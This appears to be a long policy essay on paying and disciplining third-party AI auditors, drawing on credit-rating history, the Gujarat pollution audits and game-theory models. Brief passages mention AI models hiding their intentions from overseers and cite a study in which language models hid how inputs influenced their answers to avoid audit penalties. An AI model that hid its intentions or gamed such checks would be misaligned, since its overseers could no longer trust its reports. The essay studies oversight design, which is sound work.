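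Shopping for a clean report can cost a developer much less than it gains. If a developer with a faulty system keeps buying audits until it gets one clean report or three flags, it pays for 2.44 audits on average. At $100,000 each, the 1.44 additional audits cost $144,000. They raise the chance of a clean report by 29 percentage points, which is worth nearly $2.9 million if a clean report is worth $10 million.

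If the auditors all run the same tests and miss the same faults, a second opinion doesn't help the developer, and the chance of a clean report stays at 20%. Using similar auditors therefore limits opinion shopping, but the faults they all miss stay undiscovered.

Shopping is also more tempting when audits are noisy. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) describes a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which credit raters report truthfully, but noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to exploit naive investors by shopping. In the standing example, a second auditor adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percentage points to a faulty system's chance of a clean report. The second auditor would add 25 points if each caught only half of the faults, and nothing if each caught all of them. AI auditing is new and its tests are imperfect, so developers may have a lot to gain from shopping.

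The remedy is to publish every report. The second audit, which misled readers when the developer could hide a report, then makes them better informed. Suppose a system has received one flag and one clean report. A reader who sees only the clean report, and thinks it is the only one, puts the chance of a fault at 2.3%. A reader who sees both puts it at 27%, or at 0.5% if both reports are clean.

A developer can easily evade a rule requiring publication if nobody else knows about the audit. Developers could enter each audit in a public register before the work starts, so that readers would notice a missing report. A register would also help honest developers. Without one, readers who suspect developers of shopping for auditors will discount every clean report, even from a developer that hired one auditor and accepted her verdict.

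### What credit ratings teach

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The company that issues the debt usually pays the agency, and investors rely on the rating. This resembles an AI audit that the developer pays for and the public reads.

In the model of Bolton and colleagues, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency receives a signal about the investment that is more often right than wrong, and offers the issuer a rating. Investors see the rating only if the issuer buys it. Some investors are naive and take ratings at face value, while others work out what the agency stands to gain. An agency that investors catch overstating quality loses future business.

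The agency has to weigh today's fee against that loss, and the same choice can be put in terms of the standing example. Suppose that an auditor receives $100,000 only if she issues a clean report, but her tests have produced a flag. The flag is right 64% of the time. If half of all real faults later come to light, a false clean report will expose her with probability 0.64 × 0.5 = 32%. Lying pays unless exposure would cost her more than

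$100,000 / 0.32 = $312,500

in future business. If only one fault in ten comes to light, that threshold rises to about $1.56 million, so a reputation that kept her honest before may no longer do so.

Bolton and colleagues expect ratings to become inflated in booms for this reason, and because booms bring in more investors who don't check. They also found that two agencies can serve investors worse than one, even if each rates just as a single agency would. Investors could learn more from two ratings, but the issuer can choose to buy only the more favorable one. They cite a study by Becker and Milbourn in which ratings became friendlier to issuers and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. However, another study they cite, of mortgage securities before the 2008 crash, found no general decline in standards, though it did find signs that incentives affected ratings.

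In one reform, Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed with the three main rating agencies that issuers would pay before the rating, whatever it turned out to be. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this makes the agency honest, but the issuer can still suppress a bad rating. They would therefore also make disclosure compulsory, which prevents issuers from shopping for a better rating.

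They warn that an agency paid regardless of its rating may put less effort into finding the truth. In DeAngelo's terms, the reform makes an auditor more likely to report a fault she has found, but may make her less likely to find it. The back-checks in Gujarat addressed this weakness. Payment in advance also doesn't protect the auditor from losing next year's contract. The auditor in the earlier example, whose chance of renewal falls from 90% to 50% after an adverse report, still loses $40,000 in expected income even if the developer has already paid this year's fee.

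The payer's influence is hard to judge from ratings alone, as a change in the American bond market shows. Moody's began charging issuers instead of investors in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two arrangements. The full study, from 2012, uses Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, they rose until the two no longer differed. The increase was limited to bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect larger fees or because the borrower was weaker.

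This looks like inflation, but *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) offers another explanation. An agency under contract with the issuer should work more closely with the issuer and get more private information. Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. If so, some of S&P's earlier ratings were too low because it lacked that information.

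Both effects could have occurred together. Weak borrowers have the most to gain from a flattering rating, but private information also matters most in rating them. The larger increases for bonds with larger expected fees are harder to explain by better information alone. For AI, Bonsall's result suggests that cutting the financial tie between developer and auditor may have other effects. A developer may show more to an auditor it has chosen than to one it has not, so a regime that takes away the choice should also give the auditor a right of access.

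### Who else could appoint and pay

A regulator can appoint the auditor while the company pays, as happens with listed companies in South Korea. Under an audit law in force since 2018, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must generally accept one the regulator designates for the next three. During those three years, the company can't replace the auditor for being strict. The rule may also improve audits in the years before, because an auditor in her sixth year knows that someone the company did not choose will soon review the same accounts. But an auditor whom the company can't refuse can push for a higher fee, which is a reason to fix the fee in advance, as in Gujarat.

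For AI, the money could come from at least six places:

| Who pays | What an adverse finding may cost the auditor | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The next contract | It can hire a lenient auditor |
| All developers, through a levy | Nothing, if the fund ignores their complaints | Someone has to choose the auditors |
| The state | Nothing directly, but politicians may interfere | Skilled staff are scarce and expensive |
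| A charity | A donor's support | Donors may have investments or strong opinions |
| An insurer | Little, if the insurer wants to know the risk | The insurer cares only about losses that it covers |
| Customers | Little, if they want the truth | Each customer waits for another to pay |

State inspectors have no client to please, but there are rarely enough of them. Raji and colleagues, who compared audit systems across American industries, found that public inspections are more likely to begin with a complaint or a sign of risk than to cover everyone. A 2022 American bill on algorithmic accountability would have added 75 posts at the Federal Trade Commission to oversee companies across the economy. A state body with few staff may do better to appoint and check private auditors than to carry out every audit itself.

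There is a good historical precedent for having insurers pay for inspections. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. An association that pays for the damage from explosions has a strong reason to find cracked boilers. That reason weakens if the insurer covers only a small share of the damage. If an AI developer's policy covers the first $50 million of a disaster that costs $10 billion, the insurer pays 0.5% of the cost and has little reason to fund an expensive search for faults. Koivula and Tlaie accept that the global scale of AI risks makes insurance difficult, and they want laws that clearly assign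 responsibility for harm.

Customers have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and is worth $500 to each of 1,000 customers. It is worth $500,000 to them together, but no single customer will pay for it, and once one has the report, the others can read it without paying. Customers may also care little about harm to people outside the transaction. Bolton and colleagues found that payment by investors could work as well as advance payment with compulsory disclosure, although it might need more government supervision.

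### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Leading developers might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Each assessor would move on from a developer after a set period.

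This would remove the $40,000 loss in the renewal example, provided the developer can't influence who gets the next assignment. The contribution depends on what a developer spends, so a good result can't lower it. The plan also includes a protected channel for assessors to report interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

The weak point is that the companies would join voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recruit the founding members and provide the first money. Suppose five companies pay $20 million each. If one leaves because of an adverse report, the fund loses a fifth of its budget, and its managers will know this when they choose next year's assessors. The managers, who appoint all the auditors, would then face the pressure that used to fall on individual auditors. A compulsory levy would largely remove this pressure,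 as would requiring companies to keep paying for several years after they leave.

Capital spending may also be the wrong basis for a levy. A developer that rents computing power may have much less of it than one that builds its own data centres, even if both train equally capable models. The levy would therefore give companies a reason to rearrange their accounts. A levy on the computing power used for training, whether rented or owned, would be harder to avoid in this way, though someone would have to verify how much was used.

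Like the rules in Gujarat, the fund has outside appointment and central payment, but unlike them it has no fixed rate of back-checks. The plan mentions the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews important work, but doesn't give details. It also relies partly on rotation, which Gujarat already required when auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Rotation ends a cosy relationship after a few years, but it does little if the next auditor also wants to be known as easy to work with.

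The fund would also have to decide how to choose among assessors. A committee that picks the best team for each audit can match skills to the problem, but developers will try to influence it. A lottery is harder to influence, but it may send a team that specialises in cyberattacks to examine a biological risk. The fund could group assessors by skill and draw lots within each group. If only two teams are competent, each developer would soon know both, and the lottery would offer less protection.

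### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals let developers keep choosing their auditors, and supporters hope the auditors would compete to develop better tests. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described one version in 2023, and the non-profit Fathom promotes a similar one. Under these proposals, as summarised in Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government would set standards for outcomes and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that opt in and obtain a certificate would get some protection from legal liability. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence.

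Scholl objects that verifiers would compete for business from developers, who want quick, cheap approval. He compares the verifiers to the rating agencies before 2008, which the government also recognized. If an analyst would not give a package of loans the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to go along would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for complying was about a decade away.

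The threat of losing a licence deters a verifier less if the loss would come years later. Suppose leniency brings a verifier $1 million in extra fees now and a 10% chance of losing a licence worth $20 million. If the verifier would lose the licence immediately, the expected loss is $2 million, so it does better by being honest. If it would lose the licence in ten years and it discounts the future at 10% a year, that expected loss is worth about $770,000 today, which is less than the extra fees. An AI system may also cause no visible harm for years. By then the developer will have replaced it several times, and nobody may be able to tell which verifier was at fault.

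Liability protection adds another difficulty because it is worth most to the developers that expect the most lawsuits. If these developers can approach three careful verifiers and keep the best result, almost half of the faulty systems will obtain a certificate, which will give their developers some protection from lawsuits by the people those systems harm.

Regulators could assign verifiers at random, as some people proposed for the rating agencies. Scholl thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. It would end competition for clients, but verifiers could still compete on accuracy if the regulator drew each developer's verifier by lottery and gave more tickets to verifiers whose past findings had held up. The developer would have no say in the draw. The Gujarat experiment used a similar design, in which auditors received plants at random and, in the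 second year, earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

A lottery that rewards accuracy can penalize verifiers who invent better tests, which is a problem for a field as young as AI auditing. Suppose a verifier's new test finds a fault that the standard tests miss. If the back-checker repeats only the standard tests, she will find nothing and record a false accusation, and the verifier will lose tickets despite being right. The lottery therefore needs a checker who examines the new evidence on its merits, and perhaps separate prizes for new methods. Without these, verifiers would compete to repeat the standard tests.

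So Scholl's objection seems to defeat the version in which developers choose their verifiers, unless faults come to light quickly and the regulator is willing to withdraw licences. The objection is weaker against licensing combined with assignment by lottery. But that combination loses some of the original idea's appeal, because a regulator that wanted to leave the technical work to the market would still need enough expertise to check it.

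### Who funds the evaluators now

The main outside evaluations of leading AI models today use none of these arrangements. Developers invite the evaluators, and funding comes from several sources.

Anthropic has chosen the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards are still unsettled, and it is discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

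An auditor's other work for a developer can influence her report more than the audit fee does. Suppose she earns $1 million from the audit and $10 million from other work for the same developer. If an adverse report lowers her chance of keeping the other work by five percentage points, it costs her $500,000 on average. Paying the audit fee from a common fund wouldn't change this. A rule about who pays should therefore cover everything the auditor's organisation earns from the developer, or forbid the other work.

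METR assessed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, as Tom's Guide reported, though Anthropic could review the published summary and suggest edits. This removes the fee as a source of pressure, but METR has to fund its staff from other sources.

Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It received nothing directly from AI developers. By early November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, although its policy allows them if it discloses the payment.

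These donations could influence findings in different directions. An Anthropic employee may own shares that lose value when an evaluator criticises Anthropic, but those shares might gain value from criticism of OpenAI, whose alignment tests Transluce has now agreed to examine. She may also have donated because she fears the technology and wants someone to expose its dangers, including those of her employer's systems. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone which motive is strongest, or whether any has affected Transluce's work. But the percentages let them raise the question, which they couldn't do if Transluce published only its donors' names.

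In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that such ties undermine the whole AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations that published the open letter. He mapped the members' connections with AI companies and with charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund the charities, the charities fund many of the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies and an oil-funded charity backed the bodies that inspected drilling.

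The test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading about the conflicts of the staff involved. Bak-Coleman extends this test to donors and their investments. By his standard, an accurate evaluator could still fail, because the public would have no reason to believe it.

That is a fair criterion for a body that asks for public trust, but it is different from audit accuracy. Bak-Coleman documents connections but doesn't compare the findings of evaluators with and without them. Such a comparison would be more direct evidence, and it is feasible because two evaluators with different funders could examine the same model without seeing each other's results. The Gujarat researchers could conclude that the old system was corrupted because they had a second measurement from someone with no reason to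 please the plant.

Bak-Coleman expected some evaluators to answer that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former AI company employees have sold theirs. He considers such answers irrelevant because his complaint is about the structure and how it looks. Transluce's policy had already addressed part of the complaint. Transluce owns no shares in AI developers, excludes anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control. When it publishes findings on a system, it discloses whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have given it money.

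The exclusion applies to the people who do the evaluation. For donors, Transluce relies on disclosure and its ban on editorial control, neither of which replaces the money if a large group of donors stops giving. An evaluator could protect itself better by limiting the share of its income from people connected to any one developer, or by holding a reserve large enough to cover the loss of their donations. If employees of one company provide 32% of a steady budget, a reserve of one year's spending would replace their donations for about three years, which is probably long enough to find other donors.

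## Rewarding and penalising auditors when their findings can be checked

An auditor who draws her fee from a common fund has no client to please, but she may have no reason to work hard either. A pay rule can give her one if somebody can later establish whether she was right, by repeating her tests or by waiting for a fault to cause harm. (Findings that nobody can ever check need different rules.)

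### Four ways to pay

Suppose careful testing costs an auditor $80,000 per system, while an idle auditor runs no tests and calls every system sound. As before, 10% of systems are faulty, and the careful auditor flags 80% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. The table shows how much the auditor must be paid under each rule to be better off testing carefully than being idle.

| Pay rule | Amount that makes testing worthwhile | What she is tempted to report |
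|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | No amount does | Whatever keeps her in work |
| Bounty for each confirmed fault | $1 million per fault | Too many faults |
| Bonus if a back-check agrees, with one report in five checked | $11.4 million per agreement | What she expects the checker to find |
| Fee withdrawn if a missed fault comes to light, as half do | A $2 million fee | Too many faults |

Raising a flat fee doesn't help, because the idle auditor gets the raise too.

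A bounty does reward testing. The careful auditor finds a fault in 8% of systems, so if testing costs $80,000 per system, she breaks even at a bounty of $80,000 / 0.08 = $1 million per fault. If developers improve until only 2% of systems are faulty, she finds a fault in 1.6% of them, and the bounty has to rise to $5 million. But a bounty also encourages reckless accusations. An auditor who flags all 1,000 systems and leaves the adjudicator to check them collects 100 bounties without running a test, while the careful auditor collects 80. The scheme therefore has to penalise auditors for each rejected flag.

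The bonus for agreement is so expensive because most systems are sound. The idle auditor is right 90% of the time and the careful one 93.5%, so with one report in five checked, testing raises the chance of a bonus by only 0.7 percentage points. The Gujarat auditors reported pollution readings, which are much harder to guess. A cheaper scheme penalises missed faults, the rarer and worse mistake, more heavily than false accusations. If a missed fault costs the auditor $5.3 million and a false accusation costs her $590,000, testing saves her more than it costs, and she gains nothing by flagging every system instead of none. The careful auditor would still pay about $27,000 per audit in penalties, which her fee would have to cover.

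Withdrawing the fee seems expensive for what it achieves, since the government pays $2 million for nearly every audit. An auditor can avoid missing any fault by flagging everything, so the rule also needs to charge auditors for false accusations. The rule has an advantage only when developers change their behaviour in response to the auditor, which these calculations do not include.

### Paying auditors unless they miss something

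*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a market in which developers do respond. A government requires AI companies to use private auditors but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. There are 50 auditors and 50 companies. Each auditor chooses between high quality, which leaves her 1 unit worse off, and low quality, which detects nothing.

The companies see her choice and then race each other to bring a new AI capability to market. Each company either always develops safely, never does, or does so only when it faces a high-quality auditor. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gains. If the auditor catches it, it has to slow down, to half the speed of a safe company in the main examples.

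Bova and colleagues compare two rewards. An "adversarial" incentive is a bounty for each unsafe company that the auditor catches. A "vigilant" incentive pays every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it finds that she missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 and a 60% chance that a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company, their formulas give the auditor these payoffs:

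| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row, which matters most, describes how companies learn to behave in what the paper calls the "dilemma zone", where society would prefer them to be safe but they gain by cutting corners. A high-quality auditor deters them, so she has nobody to catch. She therefore earns nothing under a bounty, however large, even though she has paid for good tools. Under the vigilant rule, she keeps her payment because she deters companies from cutting corners. The low-quality auditor loses hers because companies cut corners when she audits them and the government finds out.

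The payment has to exceed the cost of quality divided by 1 − p², where p is the chance that a low-quality auditor catches an unsafe company. If she never catches one, the payment only has to exceed the cost of quality. If she catches half of them, it has to exceed 1.33 times that cost, because she sometimes keeps the payment by luck.

In the model, auditors and companies compare themselves with a random peer and tend to copy one who is doing better. Very occasionally, one tries a different strategy at random. Under bounties, the market gets stuck with low-quality auditors and unsafe companies. Under vigilant incentives, good auditors and safe companies are common in the dilemma zone, but they don't last forever. Companies that meet only good auditors can drift into being safe all the time, since their payoff is the same either way. A low-quality auditor then gets a payoff of 1.2 instead of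 0.2 (first row), so auditors stop investing and unsafe behaviour returns.

Combining bounties with the vigilant rule did worse than the vigilant rule alone. The market for good auditing weakened a little when bounties made up 10% of the payment and collapsed when they made up 20%. Paying auditors too much is also harmful in the model, because they then slow companies down even where the risk is low and society would prefer speed.

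The model makes the demanding assumptions that companies can see how good their auditor is, that the government is strong enough to keep unaudited systems off the market, and that auditors never accuse a safe company by mistake. Bova and colleagues warn that bounties might encourage auditors to invent faults, but they don't model this, so the results don't reflect the incentive the vigilant rule gives auditors to flag everything. The benefit shrank when they reduced the number of AI companies from 50 to ten, which is closer to the number of leading developers.

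The government also has to discover what the auditors missed. In the model it always does. If it discovers only a share d of the misses, a low-quality auditor facing companies that exploit her keeps her payment the rest of the time, and quality is worth its cost only if

payment × d > 1.

With a payment of 1.2, at least 83% of misses have to be discovered. If only one in ten is, the payment has to exceed 10. A fault that causes a public accident is likely to be discovered eventually, but if a model hides its intentions inside the developer's offices, the government may never have a reason to take the money back.

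Later work hasn't settled whether real auditors would respond as the model predicts. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play users, developers and regulators. Regulators earned a bounty for catching unsafe developers. Game theory predicted that regulators would usually be lenient and developers unsafe, but regulators played by GPT-4o enforced the rules more often as the bounty rose. When users could see the regulator's reputation, those played by GPT-4o became more trusting, while those played by Mistral Large mostly did not. Because the results depend so much on the choice of language model, they are weak evidence of how audit firms would behave.

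*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) reports that earlier modelling found regulation to be effective only if users based their trust on how effective regulators were. Such trust would give regulators another reason to work hard, but this finding doesn't test the vigilant rule. Lewis-Sandy's *The Two Genie Game* (2026) doesn't test it either. It cites the model by Bova and colleagues but keeps the audit mechanism fixed and studies which of two AI systems users adopt.

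### When an honest report pays

An auditor who has worked hard and found a fault still has to decide whether to report it. Suppose that reporting will cost her future business worth B. If she hides the fault, a back-check exposes her with probability q and she pays a penalty P. She does better to report it when

q × P > B.

If $100,000 of business is at stake and the chance of a back-check is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $1 million.

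*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a version of this condition in which a participant caught misreporting also loses what it hoped to gain, which would reduce the minimum penalty here to $900,000. If instead the back-checker misses one fault in five, as the careful auditor does, the chance of exposure falls to 8% and the penalty has to exceed $1.25 million.

A small evaluator may not have $1 million. If it owns $300,000, it can't lose more than that, however large the penalty, so hiding the fault costs it at most $30,000 on average and saves it $100,000.

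Large penalties can also frighten away honest auditors. If a careful auditor overlooks a fault in 2% of the systems she examines, and back-checkers examine 10% of her reports and find every fault, they have an 18% chance of exposing at least one honest miss in 100 audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less capital than developers or insurers, and may sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems if their liability is out of proportion to their fees. The full penalty should therefore apply only when the auditor's working papers show that she knew about the fault or never ran the tests she described.

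A designer can do three things to keep the penalty within reach.

More frequent checks allow a smaller penalty. If back-checkers examine half of all reports, the penalty needs to exceed only $200,000. The checks must include clean reports. Developers will dispute flags but won't dispute a clean report, so rechecking only disputed findings would never expose a hidden fault. The regulator should also fix the back-check rate in advance, because the paradox of penalties applies to checks on auditors too. In laboratory experiments cited by Agarwal and colleagues, inspectors inspected less when punishments were higher.

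Most back-checks of clean reports will find nothing, because few of those systems are faulty. Agarwal and colleagues cite a result by Rahman that suggests it is more efficient to keep a monitor honest by occasionally causing a violation on purpose. An AI regulator could plant a known fault in a test model and send it to the auditor as if it were ordinary work. The regulator would know the right answer without paying for a second audit. The difficulty would be making the planted model look real, since an auditor who recognises it will be careful only with that one.

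Reducing the business an auditor could lose by reporting a fault also reduces the penalty needed to deter her from hiding it. If she would lose $20,000 instead of $100,000, a penalty above $200,000 is again enough. Central appointment of auditors reduces the potential loss, and so does a varied list of clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields usually treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They doubt that auditors of leading AI developers could stay below such a limit, because there are so few of these developers. An auditor may also fear that the developer will sue her over a finding that lowers its share price. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, which would reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly without excusing negligence.

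One option is to require auditors to post a bond or carry insurance. For example, an auditor might deposit $1 million before she starts and forfeit it if she hides a fault. This makes the penalty credible, but if she has to borrow the money at 8% a year, the bond costs her $80,000 a year even if she does nothing wrong. That could keep small evaluators out of the market unless fees rise or a charity lends them the deposit.

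Insurance is cheaper for the auditor but weakens the penalty, because the insurer pays it. The penalty then deters her only if her premium rises after a bad audit or if the insurer checks her work. Insurers would probably struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, since they already struggle to check what other customers do. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they can't see which AI models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' precautions.

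AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assesses the risk instead of a separate auditor. The insurer would have its own capital at stake, but only up to the policy limit.

The remedies also work together. With back-checks on 20% of reports and $50,000 of business at stake, a bond slightly above $250,000 is enough, and many more evaluators could raise that than $1 million.

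### Auditors who report probabilities

A flag doesn't tell the reader how sure the auditor is. She could report a probability instead, but she needs a reason to report the one she believes. A scoring rule is a formula that sets her pay based on the probability she reports and what later turns out to be true. It is called proper if reporting her true belief earns her the most on average.

A common proper rule, the Brier score, charges the auditor in proportion to the square of her error. Suppose the maximum charge is $1 million. If she reports a probability r, she pays $1 million × (1 − r)² if the system proves faulty and $1 million × r² if it proves sound. After careful tests that raised a flag, she believes the chance of a fault is 64%, so she expects to pay

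$1 million × [0.64 × (1 − r)² + 0.36 × r²] = $1 million × [(r − 0.64)² + 0.2304].

| Probability she reports | Expected charge |
|---|---|
| 0% | $640,000 |
| 30% | $346,000 |
| 64% | $230,400 |
| 100% | $360,000 |

Suppose an auditor believes a fault is 64% likely and reports a probability r. Once the truth is known, she is charged $1 million times the square of her error, which is the difference between r and the outcome (1 if there is a fault, 0 if not). She expects to pay least if she reports her true belief of 64%. She still expects to pay $230,400 because she is uncertain, and the payer can compensate her for this in the fee. Squaring the error is essential because, if the charge were simply proportional to the error, she would expect to pay $1 million × (0.64 − 0.28r), which is lowest when she claims to be certain of a fault.

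However, a proper rule doesn't fully protect an auditor whose client dislikes bad news. Suppose that back-checkers examine 10% of reports, and that her expected loss of business rises steadily with the probability she reports, up to $40,000 for a report of 100%. Her total cost is then

$100,000 × (r − 0.64)² + $40,000 × r,

plus an amount that doesn't depend on r. This is lowest at r = 44%, so she understates the risk by 20 percentage points. Doubling the rate of back-checks reduces the understatement to ten points, but no charge removes it completely, because a very small lie costs almost nothing under the Brier score. It is better to cut the link between her report and her future business first.

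Scoring rules are also an expensive way to buy effort. An auditor who runs no tests can report 10% for every system and expect a charge of $90,000 each time someone checks. Careful testing reduces the expected charge to about $48,000. If back-checkers examine one report in ten, testing saves her about $4,200 per audit but costs her $80,000. The maximum charge would have to exceed $19 million to make testing worthwhile. Paying for the tests directly and inspecting her working papers would usually be cheaper.

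The choice of which reports to check can also stop a proper scoring rule from rewarding honesty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked language models how much each part of an input had influenced their answers, and checked some of the claims by changing that part and seeing whether the answer changed. They proved that the Brier score is proper when the chance of a check doesn't depend on the report. But if reporting a higher influence makes a check more likely, a model can avoid penalties by reporting that no part of the input influenced its answer.

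The auditor in the example could do the same. If the chance of a back-check equals the probability she reports, an honest 64% costs her 0.64 × $230,400, or about $147,000 on average, while a report of 0% costs her nothing because nobody checks it. A regulator with a small budget could easily make this mistake, because it will want to follow up the most alarming reports. Zhang and colleagues would reserve part of the budget for checks chosen without regard to the report, which makes honesty better for the auditor than complete silence. When they explained the payoffs to five commercial language models, the models almost always switched between hiding and telling the truth when the checking rule changed. Human auditors may be less calculating, or may take longer to notice how their regulator chooses what to check.

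### Reputation and liability as substitutes

Back-checks are expensive, and relying on the auditor's reputation instead works only while that reputation is worth more to her than what she could gain from a false report.

In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation disciplines a rating agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products, such as securities made from thousands of mortgages. Otherwise the agency is sometimes too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates its ratings every time, because a good reputation makes a false rating more convincing and so more profitable. The paper also shows that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top rating rose over the eight years before it was written. This fits the model, but honest mistakes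 about house prices could also explain it.

An AI evaluator with no other line of work resembles the agency that gets most of its income from complex products. A large accounting or consulting firm has more income from other work to lose in a scandal, which should make it more careful, unless much of that income comes from the developer it audits.

Reputation matters even less when the law requires a certificate. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of research on rating agencies, describes the view that credit ratings are "regulatory licences", which issuers buy because regulations favour highly rated bonds, whether or not anyone believes the rating. The main agencies rated Lehman Brothers as a safe investment on the morning it declared bankruptcy in 2008, and they remained powerful afterwards. An AI developer that needs a certificate to sell its model might likewise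 keep paying a verifier that the public no longer trusts. More encouragingly, when Standard & Poor's began rating insurers, it used stricter standards than the agency that had previously been the only one rating them.

Liability can help where reputation fails, but only if the penalties are large enough. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged, among other things, that FTX's auditor, Prager Metis, had not properly considered whether it had the skills and resources to audit the exchange. In September 2024 the firm agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty over its FTX audits, without admitting or denying the allegations. If an auditor expects a 10% chance of such a penalty, the expected loss is $74,500, which outweighs the loss of a client only if that client is worth less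 than that to the auditor. The penalty also came almost two years after the collapse, too late to protect FTX's customers.

Regular inspections of audit firms can reveal poor work before a client collapses. Some countries have kept out inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, so the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies who were open to inspection with those who weren't. In 2016 he reported that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also seemed to manipulate their earnings less. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised experiment in Gujarat. Inspection doesn't guarantee good work, since the PCAOB still finds deficiencies in many of the audits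 it examines.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditing, which could repeat an audit with the same access, fine the auditor or withdraw her accreditation. The threat of losing accreditation can deter a firm that is too poor to pay a fine, because the firm would lose its future profits, but it has little effect on a firm that is about to close anyway. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A signature still links a partner to her old reports if she closes a disgraced firm and opens another.

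## Rewarding honest reports when nobody can check the truth

Back-checks and scoring rules depend on somebody eventually finding out whether the auditor was right, and for some of the most important questions about AI, that won't happen in time. For example, an auditor may have to judge whether a model would hide its intentions if it controlled a company's network, when no company has yet given it that control. If she wrongly says that it wouldn't, the mistake may emerge years after she has been paid.

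*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gives other reasons why the truth may be unavailable for checking a report. There may be no objective answer, as when two competent auditors disagree about whether a safeguard is "adequate". Someone may know the answer but keep it private, as a developer might with its record of false alarms. The report may also change the outcome. If an auditor's flag stops a release, nobody learns what the model would have done, so nobody can show that she was wrong.

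### Why paying auditors to agree fails

An obvious substitute is to send two auditors to each system, keep them apart, and pay both when their reports agree. Suppose that both are careful auditors from the standing example and that their errors are independent. They agree if both flag the system or neither does:

P(agree) = 0.10 × (0.8² + 0.2²) + 0.90 × (0.05² + 0.95²) = 0.068 + 0.8145 = 88.25%.

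When a rule pays auditors for agreeing with each other, two auditors who run no tests and always report "no fault" earn more than two who run tests and sometimes disagree.

Even an auditor with a careful partner has little reason to test the system. If she always reports "no fault", she agrees with her partner 87.5% of the time, because her partner reports no fault that often. Testing raises that rate by only 0.75 percentage points. If testing costs her $80,000, the bonus for agreement has to exceed $10.7 million to make it worthwhile.

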